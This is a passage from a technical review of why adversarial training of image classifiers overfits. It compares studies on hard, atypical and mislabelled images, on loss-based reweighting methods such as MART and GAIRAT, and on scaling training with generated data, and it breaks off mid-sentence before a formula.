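Liu and colleagues trained separate networks on the easiest 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, a random 10,000, and the hardest 10,000, with equal numbers from each class in every set. PGD training for 200 epochs with a perturbation limit of 8/255 worked on the easiest and random sets but failed on the hardest. The network trained on the hardest images fitted many of them, but its robust test accuracy never rose clearly above the 10% expected from guessing.

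Poor optimisation did not cause the failure. Lowering the learning rate and switching the optimiser to Adam did not help, although Adam fitted the training images better. Training for 600 epochs still left a very wide gap between training and test accuracy. Training on the hardest 20,000 SVHN images failed in the same way.

Ordinary training on the hardest 10,000 images, by contrast, produced a usable classifier. The comparison is inexact because Liu and colleagues ranked the images separately for each kind of training, so the two sets of "hardest" images differ.

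In a similar experiment, Lee and colleagues trained models on either the easiest or the hardest 10,000 images and measured robustness with the A3 attack.

| Training | ε | Standard accuracy, easiest (%) | Standard accuracy, hardest (%) | Robust accuracy, easiest (%) | Robust accuracy, hardest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 78.46 | 77.60 | – | – |
| PGD | 2/255 | 75.66 | 45.47 | 62.00 | 22.54 |
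| PGD | 4/255 | 69.65 | 32.17 | 51.51 | 9.04 |
| PGD | 8/255 | 61.63 | 19.92 | 39.56 | 8.68 |

The hardest images were almost as useful as the easiest in ordinary training, but nearly useless in adversarial training at 8/255. Standard accuracy was above chance, so the network had learned a little about the classes, but the attack could undo all of it.

At 2/255, however, training on the hardest images alone gave a robust accuracy of 22.54%, well above chance, so they contain something that helps against small perturbations. This fits the deletion experiments, in which removing the hardest 10% lowered robust accuracy at 2/255 and raised it at 8/255.

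An uneven mix of classes may have contributed to Lee and colleagues' result, but it cannot be the main reason, because Liu and colleagues' balanced sets also failed.

A larger limitation of both studies is that a network trained only on hard images gets no clear examples of any class. Its failure therefore does not show that hard images are useless to a network that has already learned from easy ones.

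Hard images also account for much of the standard accuracy lost in adversarial training. Dong and colleagues measured the gap in standard accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training on the same images. Deleting images at random left the gap unchanged or widened it, while deleting the hardest first gradually closed it. With only the easiest 10% left, the two kinds of training gave about the same standard accuracy. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, a gap of 17 points remained with the easiest 20%, so the two kinds of training may match only on very small and very easy sets. Ordinary training also works relatively badly when the training set contains only easy images, which would close the gap even if adversarial training didn't improve.

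### How steeply the networks' outputs change

Liu and colleagues looked for a trace of the hard images in the networks themselves, using the Lipschitz constant. This is the smallest number *L* for which

$$\|f(x_1)-f(x_2)\|\le L\,\|x_1-x_2\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs. It limits how far the output can move when the input changes by a given amount. If *L* is 100, a change of size 0.01 can move the output by at most 1. A network with a small constant is therefore hard to fool with a small perturbation, provided that its scores for the different classes are well apart.

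Nobody can compute the constant exactly for a modern deep network, so Liu and colleagues estimated an upper bound for each of their networks trained on 10,000 images. The figures below are in units of 10,000.

| Training images | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest 10,000 | 5.9 | 6.1 | 14.5 |
| Random 10,000 | 29.0 | 80.0 | 93.6 |
| Hardest 10,000 | 72.4 | 117.6 | 567.2 |

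With a perturbation budget of 8/255, the bound is about 39 times higher for the hardest images than for the easiest, compared with 12 times at 2/255. At 8/255 it rose during training in all three cases, and fastest for the hardest images. This would be expected if hard images lie close to images of another class, because a network can then fit both only if its output changes sharply over a short distance, and a larger budget leaves less room for that change.

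The estimates are weaker evidence than the size of the differences suggests, because they are upper bounds and can lie far above the true constant. A bound of 5.67 million would allow an input change of one millionth to move the output by more than 5, which is too loose to usefully describe how a real network behaves. The constant also grows if training multiplies all of a network's scores by the same factor, even though this changes no classification and makes no attack easier. The ranking of the three networks agrees with their robust accuracy, but the bounds do not show how much of their vulnerability comes from steepness.

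### Tests of memorisation

If a network memorises an image, it should classify that image correctly only when the image is in the training set. Lee and colleagues tested this by training one network adversarially on all of CIFAR-10 and another on the 45,000 images left after removing the hardest 5,000. They attacked both networks on those 5,000 images. Robust accuracy was as high as 100% for the network trained on them and about 0% for the other. When they repeated the test with the easiest 5,000, the network that had never seen the images still classified many of them correctly.

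From this they argue that hard images must contain a "memorisation feature", which helps the network classify the training image under attack but does not help it classify new images. If hard images had ordinary robust features, which also occur in other images, the network trained on the other 45,000 images should classify at least some of the hard ones correctly under attack. If they had only features that an attack can reverse, no network could reach 100% accuracy on them under attack, even in training.

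One problem with this argument is that the 0% follows largely from how Lee and colleagues chose the images. They picked the 5,000 that networks most often misclassified while training on them, even without an attack, so a network that never trained on them would predictably get them wrong under attack.

The experiment also removed all 5,000 examples at once. If a dozen of them showed the same unusual bird, a network might learn the bird from eleven photographs and recognise the twelfth, but the experiment would remove all twelve. It would therefore give the same result for a rare robust feature as for a memorisation feature.

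A test with shuffled labels avoids both problems. Lee and colleagues gave the hardest 5,000 images random labels and trained on the whole set. They compared the result with training on the original labels and with training without those images. The figures are from the end of training.

| Hardest 5,000 images | Standard accuracy, PGD training (%) | Robust accuracy, PGD training (%) | Standard accuracy, TRADES (%) | Robust accuracy, TRADES (%) |
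|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 86.82 | 46.07 | 84.83 | 46.69 |
| Random labels | 82.31 | 45.67 | 82.11 | 46.15 |
| Deleted | 85.99 | 48.81 | 84.71 | 48.78 |

Giving the hardest images random labels lowered robust accuracy by only about half a point, little more than the likely difference between two runs of the same experiment. With PGD training, robust accuracy also followed much the same course throughout training as it did with the correct labels. Shuffling the labels of the easiest 5,000 images, however, made robust accuracy decline steadily. Training on the hardest images with correct labels therefore gave hardly more robustness than training on them with random labels, and leaving them out gave more than either. This is the study's best evidence that fitting these images is harmful whatever their labels.

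The results differed for standard accuracy, which random labels lowered by 4.5 points with PGD training and 2.7 points with TRADES. Most of the original labels must therefore have been informative. Deleting the images lowered standard accuracy by less than one point, so most of the damage came from the false labels rather than the loss of the true ones.

### Unusual images in CIFAR-100

The tests so far leave open whether fitting a hard image helps with similar images in the test set. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, examined this with a score that considers one training image at a time. The memorisation value of an image $x_i$ in a training set *D* is

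$$\Pr\big[F_{D}(x_i)=y_i\big]-\Pr\big[F_{D\setminus x_i}(x_i)=y_i\big]$$

where $F_D$ is a network trained on the whole set and $F_{D\setminus x_i}$ a network trained without that image. A value of 0.15 means that training on the image raises the chance of classifying it correctly by 15 percentage points. Xu and colleagues call an image atypical above 0.15 and typical below 0.02. About 40% of CIFAR-100 is atypical, compared with a little over 10% of CIFAR-10. The values come from ordinary training, so atypical images are not necessarily the same as those that are hard in adversarial training.

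A similar calculation finds the test images that depend on a particular atypical training image. These test images usually look like the training image, for example because they show the same uncommon species of bird. In ordinary training, fitting the training image helps the network classify them.

In adversarial training, fitting atypical training images helps only with unperturbed test images. Xu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and a 28-layer Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 with PGD for 200 epochs. By the end, both models classified nearly all the atypical training images correctly without an attack. Under attack, the ResNet-18 classified about 80% of them correctly and the Wide ResNet about 100%. On atypical test images, standard accuracy rose gradually to about 40%, but robust accuracy stayed near 10% throughout training. Xu and colleagues attribute this to rarity, since a training set may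 contain only one or a few examples of each unusual kind of image, and robust learning needs more examples than ordinary learning.

Fitting atypical images therefore helps a model classify new images, but not when those images are attacked. This would explain why deleting hard images usually lowers standard accuracy even when it improves robustness.

Training on atypical images also made networks less accurate on typical ones. Xu and colleagues trained networks on all the typical images in CIFAR-100, adding none, 20% or all of the atypical ones. A ResNet-18 trained without atypical images reached 92% standard and 52% robust accuracy on typical test images at the end of training. With all the atypical images, it reached 85% and 44%. The smaller training set gave the better result, so the amount of data cannot explain the difference. The effect was weaker on CIFAR-10, which has fewer atypical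 images.

Xu and colleagues' choice of test images could have favoured this result, because they left out every test image that atypical training images clearly help to classify. But on the same test images, including the atypical images in ordinary training did no harm and helped slightly on CIFAR-100, so the harm is specific to adversarial training.

Their explanation is that some atypical images resemble another class. One photograph labelled "plate" looks much like an apple, and a network that learns to label such images as plates will misclassify apples. As evidence, they report that the average distance between typical images of different classes, measured in the network's second-to-last layer, fell from 0.66 without atypical images to 0.59 with all of them. However, the formula they print is for cosine similarity, where a lower value means the classes are further apart, so the measurement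 supports their explanation only if the formula is a misprint. They also added atypical images at random, so the experiment shows that these images do harm on average, but not that the ones resembling another class cause it.

Timing also matters. In a separate 160-epoch run on CIFAR-100, Xu and colleagues recorded accuracy at two checkpoints, one where robust accuracy peaked, soon after the first learning-rate cut, and one where standard accuracy peaked, near the end.

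| Test images | Standard accuracy, most robust checkpoint (%) | Standard accuracy, late checkpoint (%) | Robust accuracy, most robust checkpoint (%) | Robust accuracy, late checkpoint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 56.9 | 57.8 | 27.4 | 21.9 |
| Typical | 90.6 | 88.3 | 59.0 | 51.0 |
| Atypical | 29.5 | 40.1 | 7.7 | 8.3 |

Between the two checkpoints, the network gained more than 10 points of standard accuracy on atypical images and lost 8 points of robust accuracy on typical ones. Robust overfitting here comes mostly from typical images that the network had previously classified correctly under attack. Dong and colleagues had similarly conjectured that a network may forget robust features while it fits hard images.

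The early checkpoint also scored higher on typical images (59.0%) than the network trained to the end without any atypical images (52%). The two runs used different schedules, but the comparison suggests that atypical images do most of their harm late in training and that early stopping avoids much of it.

These figures all come from PGD attacks, which can overstate robustness. This matters less here than in most comparisons. A stronger attack could only lower the 10% on atypical images, and if hard images inflate PGD scores, as the deletion experiments suggest, the true harm to typical images may exceed 8 points.

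### Wrong labels as a rival explanation

The simplest possible explanation for why memorising a hard image does harm is that its label is wrong. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues raised this possibility in *How Benign Is Benign Overfitting?* (2020), which both Xu and colleagues and Dong and colleagues cite for the idea that fitting mislabelled images may make networks vulnerable. Adversarial training should make the problem worse. To fit a deer labelled "car", a network needs to give the wrong answer only at a single point in ordinary training, but everywhere within ε of that point in adversarial training. An attacker can then push nearby images of deer into this region.

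Dong and colleagues reply that their hard images are "not simply label noise". They inspected the images themselves, and they cite research that found only a very small share of wrong labels in standard benchmark datasets. If that is right, most of the 10,000 images in the hardest fifth of CIFAR-10 cannot be mislabelled. Lee and colleagues' shuffling test supports this, since random labels would not have lowered standard accuracy so much if most of the labels had already been wrong. Liu and colleagues did find that some of the very hardest images look mislabelled, so removing wrong labels may still contribute to the gain from deleting a small share of hard images.

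Labels can also become wrong during training, which the reply does not cover. Adversarial training gives each perturbed image the label of the original. If a photograph labeled "cat" already looks almost as much like a dog, a perturbation within the budget could change it enough that a careful observer would call it a dog. The network would then train on that image with the wrong label. Inspecting the original dataset would not reveal the error, because "cat" is correct for the original photograph.

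Dong, Liu and Shang later studied label noise in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2022), which Lee and colleagues describe as a method against overfitting caused by label noise and a shift in the data distribution. The three had already hinted at label noise in their 2021 study, where they noted that even people cannot easily identify the perturbed versions of the hardest images.

This version of the explanation and the memorisation account both predict three of the results above, so those results don't favour either one. In this version, a larger perturbation budget would carry more images across the true boundary, so hard images should do more harm as ε grows. Ordinary training would be unaffected because it doesn't perturb the images. If the labels of the hardest images are already unreliable after perturbation, replacing those labels with random ones should make little difference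 to robustness. A direct test would be to show people the perturbed training images and count how often they disagree with the labels.

### Why the explanations are hard to separate

Hard images tend to be rare, ambiguous and close to a decision boundary all at once. Dong and colleagues found that when an image has low learning stability, the network also gives its correct class a low probability, takes longer to classify it correctly for the first time, and changes its prediction after only a small perturbation. An experiment that selects images by one of these properties largely selects for the others too. So nobody can tell which property produced the result when Liu and colleagues train on the hardest 10,000 images, or when Lee and colleagues shuffle the labels of the hardest 5,000.

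An image's closeness to the decision boundary is especially hard to interpret because the network learns that boundary during training. The image may be close because it really is halfway between two classes, or because the network was trained on too few similar images to place the boundary well. Adding similar images should move the boundary away and make the image useful if there were too few before, but might do further harm if the image is ambiguous, since the new images would be ambiguous too.

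Two experiments could separate these possibilities. The first is to add new, correctly labelled photographs that resemble the rare training images, and check whether robust accuracy on similar test images rises above the 10% that Xu and colleagues observed. The second is to have several people label each hard image, then delete only the images on which they disagree. If this helped as much as deleting all the hard images, ambiguity would be the cause, and the clear but unusual images could stay in the training set.

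## Experiments that blame easy examples or favour hard ones

The evidence so far suggests that fitting hard images causes at least part of robust overfitting. Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, concluded nearly the opposite and attributed it to images with a small loss. Other researchers had already designed training methods that give hard images more weight and reported large gains in robustness.

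### Removing images by their current loss

Yu and colleagues first trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with perturbation budgets from 0 to 10/255. Robust accuracy declined late in training only with large budgets. Most training images had small losses when the budget was small, but with large budgets, many had small losses and many had large ones. Either group could have caused the decline, so they removed each in turn, at a budget of 8/255.

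In one test, they left out images whose loss fell within a chosen low range, starting at the beginning of training. In another, they left out images in a chosen high range, but only from about epoch 100, when the learning rate was cut, to keep training stable. Leaving out the small-loss images eliminated the late decline, while leaving out the large-loss images left it basically unchanged. They saw the same contrast on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with a 34-layer Wide ResNet, and with ℓ2 attacks of size 128/255. They present these results as curves of robust test accuracy, which clearly show whether a decline occurred but make it hard to judge differences of a point or less in peak robustness.

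Yu and colleagues do not recommend leaving images out, because a smaller training set costs robustness. Instead they propose minimum loss constrained adversarial training (MLCAT), which sets a loss threshold: 1.5 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and 4.0 on CIFAR-100. Images above the threshold go through training as usual. For images below it, the program raises the loss in one of two ways:

- Loss scaling multiplies the loss by whatever factor brings it up to the threshold. An image with a loss of 0.1 gets a factor of 15, so its gradient counts 15 times as much.
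- Weight perturbation shifts the network's weights in the direction that increases the loss on the low-loss images, and computes the training update from there.

The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18, with a 20-step PGD attack.

| Training method | PGD, best checkpoint (%) | PGD, last checkpoint (%) | AutoAttack, best checkpoint (%) | AutoAttack, last checkpoint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
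| Plain PGD training | 52.29 | 44.43 | 47.99 | 42.08 |
| MLCAT, loss scaling | 56.90 | 56.87 | 28.12 | 26.93 |
| MLCAT, weight perturbation | 58.48 | 57.65 | 50.70 | 50.32 |

Loss scaling almost eliminated the decline, but it produced a network that AutoAttack breaks easily. On SVHN, a Wide ResNet trained this way scored 78.96% under PGD but only 34.66% under AutoAttack. Yu and colleagues reply that they designed loss scaling only to verify the cause of robust overfitting. It is weak evidence even for that purpose, because a network that never gets above 28% under AutoAttack has little robustness to lose.

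The gain from weight perturbation holds up better. The method added 2.71 points under AutoAttack at the best checkpoint and raised standard accuracy from 82.11% to 84.1%. But most of the gain seems to come from perturbing the weights at all. Adversarial weight perturbation, an earlier method that shifts the weights to increase the loss on all images, reached 49.94% under AutoAttack in the same set-up. Targeting the small-loss images therefore added only 0.76 points, though this is well above the variation of about 0.1 between runs.

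### Current loss and average difficulty

MLCAT's low-loss group can include images that the network still misclassifies under attack, so a small loss in this sense does not mean that an image is easy. A cross-entropy loss of 1.5 corresponds to a probability of 22% for the correct class, and a loss of 4.0 to less than 2%.

The removal experiments also differ from fixed deletion in several ways:

| | Dong and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
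|---|---|---|
| How they rank images | Learning stability over all epochs, averaged over ten runs | Loss on the perturbed image at the current point in training |
| How long an image stays out | Throughout training | While its loss is in the chosen range |
| What they measure | Peak robust accuracy and its late decline | Mainly the late decline |

Yu and colleagues describe deletion as a special case of MLCAT in which low-loss images contribute nothing to the update. An image therefore returns if its loss rises again, which is the basis for the entry on how long an image stays out.

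Suppose that, under attack, a network misclassifies a blurred photograph of a deer for the first 110 of 200 epochs and then memorises it. The photograph is hard on average, because the network got it wrong in more than half of the epochs, but its loss is small for most of the last 90. Dong and colleagues would delete it before training, and removing small-loss images would exclude it as soon as the network began to fit it closely. Both methods would stop the network from fully memorising it. Removing large-loss images would exclude it at epoch 100, but only until its loss dropped, perhaps because the network had improved on similar images. The network could then memorise it.

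So both groups could be right about their own experiments. This is an inference, but one of Yu and colleagues' results partly supports it. They found that images whose losses became small only after the learning-rate cut caused most of the decline, so images that had been easy all along were not the main cause. Networks can also fit hard images closely by the end of training. In Lee and colleagues' memorisation test, robust accuracy on the hardest 5,000 training images reached as much as 100%, so most of these images probably had small losses by then.

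However, the images that reached the low range late probably include many of medium difficulty, and Yu and colleagues did not compare them with a ranking by average difficulty. They also offer a different explanation, which is that as the network becomes more robust, the attack on some images becomes too weak to be useful for training, and continuing to train on them does harm. This explanation also predicts that images whose losses fall late are the harmful ones.

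The result for large-loss images is harder to reconcile. Lee and colleagues also dropped hard images partway through training, in their experiment with 20,000 images, and robust accuracy then rose instead of falling, so the timing of the removal cannot by itself explain the difference. The results may differ because images returned to training when their losses fell. Yu and colleagues may also have removed too few images, since Dong and colleagues had to delete about 30% of CIFAR-10 before the decline disappeared under PGD training. One could test this directly by ranking the images by average difficulty in advance, excluding low-loss images only if they belonged to the hardest third, and then repeating this with the easiest third.

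Ge, Li and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test in *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training*. They ranked images by a running average of the probability the network assigned to the correct class under attack, taken just before the first learning-rate cut at epoch 50. They then continued TRADES training with different loss weights for the hardest or the easiest 30%. Raising the weight of the clean loss on the hardest images from 1 to 1.5 increased standard accuracy but caused severe robust overfitting. Lowering it to 0.5 reduced the overfitting but also reduced standard accuracy a lot. Making the same changes for the easiest images had little effect.

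Ge and colleagues also found that a heavier robustness penalty on easy images reduced the late decline. If consistently easy images caused robust overfitting, the heavier penalty should have made the decline worse. This supports the view that the harmful small-loss images are ones that used to be hard, although the curves come from PGD attacks and the training method differs from the one Yu and colleagues used.

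Recent work on ordinary training shows that accuracy can depend considerably on how images are ranked by loss and on whether they are removed permanently. In *Beyond Loss Values*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) left out about half of the CIFAR-100 training images at random. Leaving out the same images throughout training gave 72.1% standard accuracy, while choosing new ones each epoch gave 75.3%. They also tested InfoBatch, a method that leaves out images with below-average current loss, on a version of CIFAR-100 with real labelling errors. Accuracy was 56.0% with the current loss, but 60.7% when they ranked images by how closely their recent loss history followed that of a clean reference set. These experiments involve no attacks, so they don't show which images cause robust overfitting.

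### Two methods that give hard images more weight

Misclassification Aware Adversarial Training (MART) grew out of an experiment by Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*. They trained an 8-layer network adversarially on CIFAR-10 and selected the 13% of training images that it misclassified even without an attack, along with an equal number that it classified correctly. They then retrained the network, perturbing all the training images except those in one of the two groups. Leaving the misclassified images unperturbed greatly reduced robust accuracy, while leaving the correctly classified ones unperturbed reduced it only slightly.

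Wang and colleagues did not remove any images in this experiment, though they take the result as a sign that misclassified images, unlike others, cannot be removed without harm. The network still trained on the clean versions of the misclassified images and could fit them with features that an attack can reverse. Deletion takes away the clean versions too, so the experiment does not contradict the finding that deleting the hardest 10% of examples can improve robustness.

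The MART loss for an image $x$ with label $y$ and perturbed version $\hat x$ is

$$\mathrm{BCE}\big(p(\hat x),y\big)\;+\;\lambda\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(\hat x)\big)\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)$$

where $p$ lists the predicted probabilities and $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class. BCE, or boosted cross-entropy, is the usual cross-entropy plus a penalty on the most likely wrong class. The KL term penalises differences between the two predictions, as in TRADES. The last factor is 0.1 if the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and 0.8 if it gives it 0.2, so the KL term counts eight times as much for the harder image. This term does not use the label. The extra weight on hard images therefore rewards stable predictions, whether or not they are correct.

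With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, MART reached 55.57% under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 50.25% for TRADES and 47.55% for plain PGD training.

Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT) changes the weights more drastically. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) argue in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* that even large networks lack the capacity to fit every perturbed image, so training should concentrate on images near the decision boundary. They also blame easy images for robust overfitting. After the learning rate falls, the network correctly classifies a growing number of training images even under attack, and they think the few it still gets wrong then have too little influence on training.

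To estimate an image's distance from the boundary, GAIRAT counts the PGD steps κ, out of a maximum of K, for which the network still classifies the image correctly. The image's weight is

$$\omega=\frac{1+\tanh\!\big(\lambda+5\,(1-2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

which the program then rescales within each batch. The constant λ controls how unequal the weights are, and a very large value makes them all equal. With λ = 0 and K = 10, the weight is almost 1 for an image that the network misclassifies from the start, 0.98 for one that resists three steps, 0.5 for five, 0.02 for seven and 0.00005 for all ten. An image that resists the whole attack counts about 22,000 times less than one the network already gets wrong. In practice, GAIRAT with these settings deletes the easiest images for as long as they remain easy.

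On CIFAR-10 with a 32-layer Wide ResNet, GAIRAT raised the best robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 51.96% to 57.81% and lowered standard accuracy from 86.92% to 85.75%. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also report that it relieves robust overfitting, but their figures for this network are mixed. Between the best and last checkpoints, robust accuracy under the 20-step attack fell by 4.1 points with GAIRAT and 5.2 with plain adversarial training. Under a stronger version with five random starts of 40 steps each, the drops were 5.3 and 5.2 points.

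### What stronger attacks did to the gains

A GAIRAT network trained with additional images scored 59% under AutoAttack. Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) retrained the network on CIFAR-10 alone to exclude the effect of those images (*Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*). They then attacked it with a modified PGD that multiplies the network's class scores by a constant α before converting them to probabilities. This changes the gradient that the attack follows, but not which class has the highest score.

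With α = 10, GAIRAT's robust accuracy fell from 53.76% to 43.89%, below the 46.73% reported for plain adversarial training. Plain adversarial training was most vulnerable to the ordinary attack (α = 1) and scored higher at α = 10. Increasing the PGD steps to 200 had hardly affected GAIRAT.

Hitaj and colleagues attribute the result to gradients that are too weak until the scores are rescaled. But PGD uses only the sign of each gradient component, so weak gradients should not matter unless they round to zero. The direction of the gradient may be a better explanation. The cross-entropy gradient pushes an image towards every wrong class at once, in proportion to the probability of each. Suppose that a network gives a cat photograph a score of 1.0 for "cat", 0.9 for "dog" and 0 for eight other classes. "Dog" then gets only 24% of the push, even though it is by far the easiest target. Multiplying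 the scores by 10 raises its share to 99.9%. If GAIRAT produces networks with such flat scores, ordinary PGD pushes images mostly towards harder targets, however many steps it takes.

*One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that the robust accuracy of MAIL, another reweighting method, also tends to fall as α increases. It adds that earlier methods tended to be designed for robustness against PGD because AutoAttack was still fairly new.

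Dong and colleagues compared GAIRAT and MART with the methods they modify, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Training method | PGD, 10 steps (%) | PGD, 1,000 steps (%) | Square Attack (%) | RayS (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 52.07 | 51.04 | 56.19 | 56.86 | 48.12 |
| GAIRAT | 59.51 | 59.33 | 41.98 | 44.17 | 32.34 |
| TRADES | 52.56 | 51.75 | 55.20 | 55.63 | 48.58 |
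| MART | 53.81 | 53.39 | 52.76 | 53.45 | 46.57 |

GAIRAT beat plain PGD training under the 10-step attack but trailed it by almost 16 points under AutoAttack, and MART went from leading TRADES by 1.25 points to trailing it by 2.01. Using 1,000 PGD steps instead of 10 would not have exposed either problem.

A comparison with Square Attack or RayS, which don't use gradients, would have revealed the problem. PGD has full access to the network, so it should find more adversarial examples than an attack that uses only the outputs. It did against models trained with plain PGD training or TRADES, but Square Attack was far more successful against GAIRAT and slightly more successful against MART. Wang and colleagues had run a similar check on MART with SPSA, which also works without gradients, and found nothing wrong.

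These results remove most of the evidence that giving hard images more weight improves robustness. Ge and colleagues also list both MART and GAIRAT as making robust overfitting worse. In 2021, before MLCAT, Dong and colleagues looked for an existing method that reliably gained robustness by learning hard images properly, without a larger network, and found none. MLCAT's weight-perturbation version trains on every image and does better than plain PGD training under AutoAttack, so a method can keep hard images and still improve robustness.

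### How hard images inflate PGD scores

Hard images can make PGD scores misleading even when training gives every image the same weight. Dong and colleagues measured the gap between robust accuracy under 10-step PGD and under AutoAttack. The gap narrowed considerably as they deleted more of the hardest images, but stayed about the same when they deleted images at random.

To find out why, they started with 10,000 easy CIFAR-10 images, split equally among the classes, and added hard images from selected classes. The gap widened only a little when they added 500 hard images of either airplanes or ships, but it widened substantially when they added hard images of both, mostly because of the results for ships. It did not widen much when they combined hard images of horses with those of airplanes or ships, or when they added easy images of airplanes and ships.

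The effect therefore seems to require ambiguous images from two similar classes, such as a grey shape against a blue background that could be either an airplane or a ship. Dong and colleagues suggest that the training attack starts from similar features in both kinds of image but has to move towards different classes, so it is worse at finding features that mislead the network. They did not test this mechanism directly.

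Deleting hard examples can raise robust accuracy under one attack and lower it under another. When Lee and colleagues deleted the hardest 10% of CIFAR-10 with PGD training at 8/255, robust accuracy rose under A3 but fell under PGD, so the gap between the two scores shrank from 4.64 to 3.62 points.

The choice of attack also affects how serious robust overfitting looks. In Yu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment with plain PGD training, robust accuracy fell from the best checkpoint to the last by 7.86 points when measured with PGD, but by 5.91 points with AutoAttack. PGD curves can therefore exaggerate both the late decline and the benefit of any method that prevents it.

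## Experiments with extra and generated data

Adding images has raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by almost twenty percentage points under a strong attack, while deleting or reweighting images has seldom raised it by more than two or three. Large networks trained on the 50,000 original photographs reach about 55% under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, while one trained on 300 million generated images reached 73.71%. Standard accuracy also rose, from about 84% to almost 94%, whereas deleting hard images nearly always lowered it.

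### From unlabelled photographs to generated images

The first large gains came from photographs without labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, picked the 500,000 images most like CIFAR-10 from a collection of 80 million small pictures. They trained an ordinary classifier on the labelled photographs, used its predictions as labels for the new images, and then ran adversarial training on both sets. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues proposed a similar method the same year in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*

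Ghosh, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction*, write the training problem as

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{\gamma}{|S_l|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S_l}\ell_{\text{adv}}(\theta,x,y)\;+\;\frac{1-\gamma}{|S_u|}\sum_{x\in S_u}\ell_{\text{adv}}\big(\theta,x,\hat f(x)\big)$$

where $S_l$ is the labelled set, $S_u$ the unlabelled set, $\hat f$ the ordinary classifier that supplies the missing labels, and $\ell_{\text{adv}}$ the loss on the perturbed image. The weight γ keeps the new images from swamping the old ones. With γ at 0.5 and ten times as many unlabelled images, each labelled photograph counts ten times as much as each unlabelled one.

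They also reran the method with TRADES, using a 28-layer Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 (ε of about 8/255) and a 16-layer one on SVHN (about 4/255).

| Dataset | Extra images | Standard accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 84.9 | 49.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 500,000 photographs | 89.7 | 58.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 million generated | 85.7 | 58.4 |
| SVHN | None | 94.4 | 68.3 |
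| SVHN | 531,000 photographs | 97.1 | 75.3 |
| SVHN | 1 million generated | 97.4 | 75.2 |

The CIFAR-10 baseline is weak, since other groups reach about 54% with the same network and no extra images. But those groups' recipes also gain about nine points from a million generated images, so the size of the improvement is realistic. Replacing the predicted labels with true ones made a negligible difference, which suggests that adversarial training is limited more by a shortage of images than of labels.

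Researchers soon turned to images generated by diffusion models, networks that learn to remove noise from pictures and can then turn pure noise into new ones. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) made 100 million images this way and, according to Ghosh and colleagues, reached around 65% robust accuracy with a 70-layer Wide ResNet. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used a newer diffusion model called EDM, with no photographs beyond the original dataset, and reached 70.69% with half as many images.

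Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used up to 300 million distinct images. They calculated that a training step with ten PGD steps and the TRADES loss takes about as much computation as 27 forward passes, compared with 3 in ordinary training. For Wide ResNets, they put total training compute at roughly 7,822 × the number of weights × the number of images processed, in floating-point operations (FLOPs).

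The table applies this formula to the best network in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) and to three earlier results from Wang, Pang and colleagues that the paper lists for comparison. In this line of work, an epoch means 50,000 processed images, regardless of the size of the training set.

| Network | Distinct generated images | Images processed | Approximate compute (FLOPs) | Standard accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
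|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, 28 layers | 1 million | 20 million | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 91.12 | 63.35 |
| Wide ResNet, 28 layers | 20 million | 120 million | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 92.44 | 67.31 |
| Wide ResNet, 70 layers | 50 million | 100 million | 2 × 10²⁰ | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| Wide ResNet, 94 layers | 300 million | 500 million | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 93.68 | 73.71 |

Each row uses six or seven times the compute of the row before it. Robust accuracy rises by 3.96, 3.38 and then 3.02 points, so the gains were shrinking slowly but had not stopped by 2024.

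More recent gains have come from changes to the network and the training signal as well as from more images. With 50 million generated images, a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches, reached 71.31% robust accuracy. Huang and colleagues raised this to 72.03%, with 95.13% standard accuracy, by also training the classifier's internal features to match those of the diffusion model. Matching features helped less when there were more generated images. For the 28-layer Wide ResNet, it added 0.74 points with 1 million images and 0.55 with 20 million. For the transformer, it added 1.27 points with 20 million and 0.72 with 50 million.

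### Where the gains flatten

Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight Wide ResNets, with 6 to 316 million weights, on sets of 5 to 100 million generated images. With rare exceptions, each network trained on each image only once. They measured image quality by FID (Fréchet inception distance), which compares the overall statistics of a generated set with those of real photographs. A lower FID is better, and 0 means the statistics match. The FIDs of their seven image sources ranged from 1.65 to 35.54.

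They then fitted a formula for the TRADES loss on attacked test images. With *N* for the number of weights and *D* for the number of images, it can be written as

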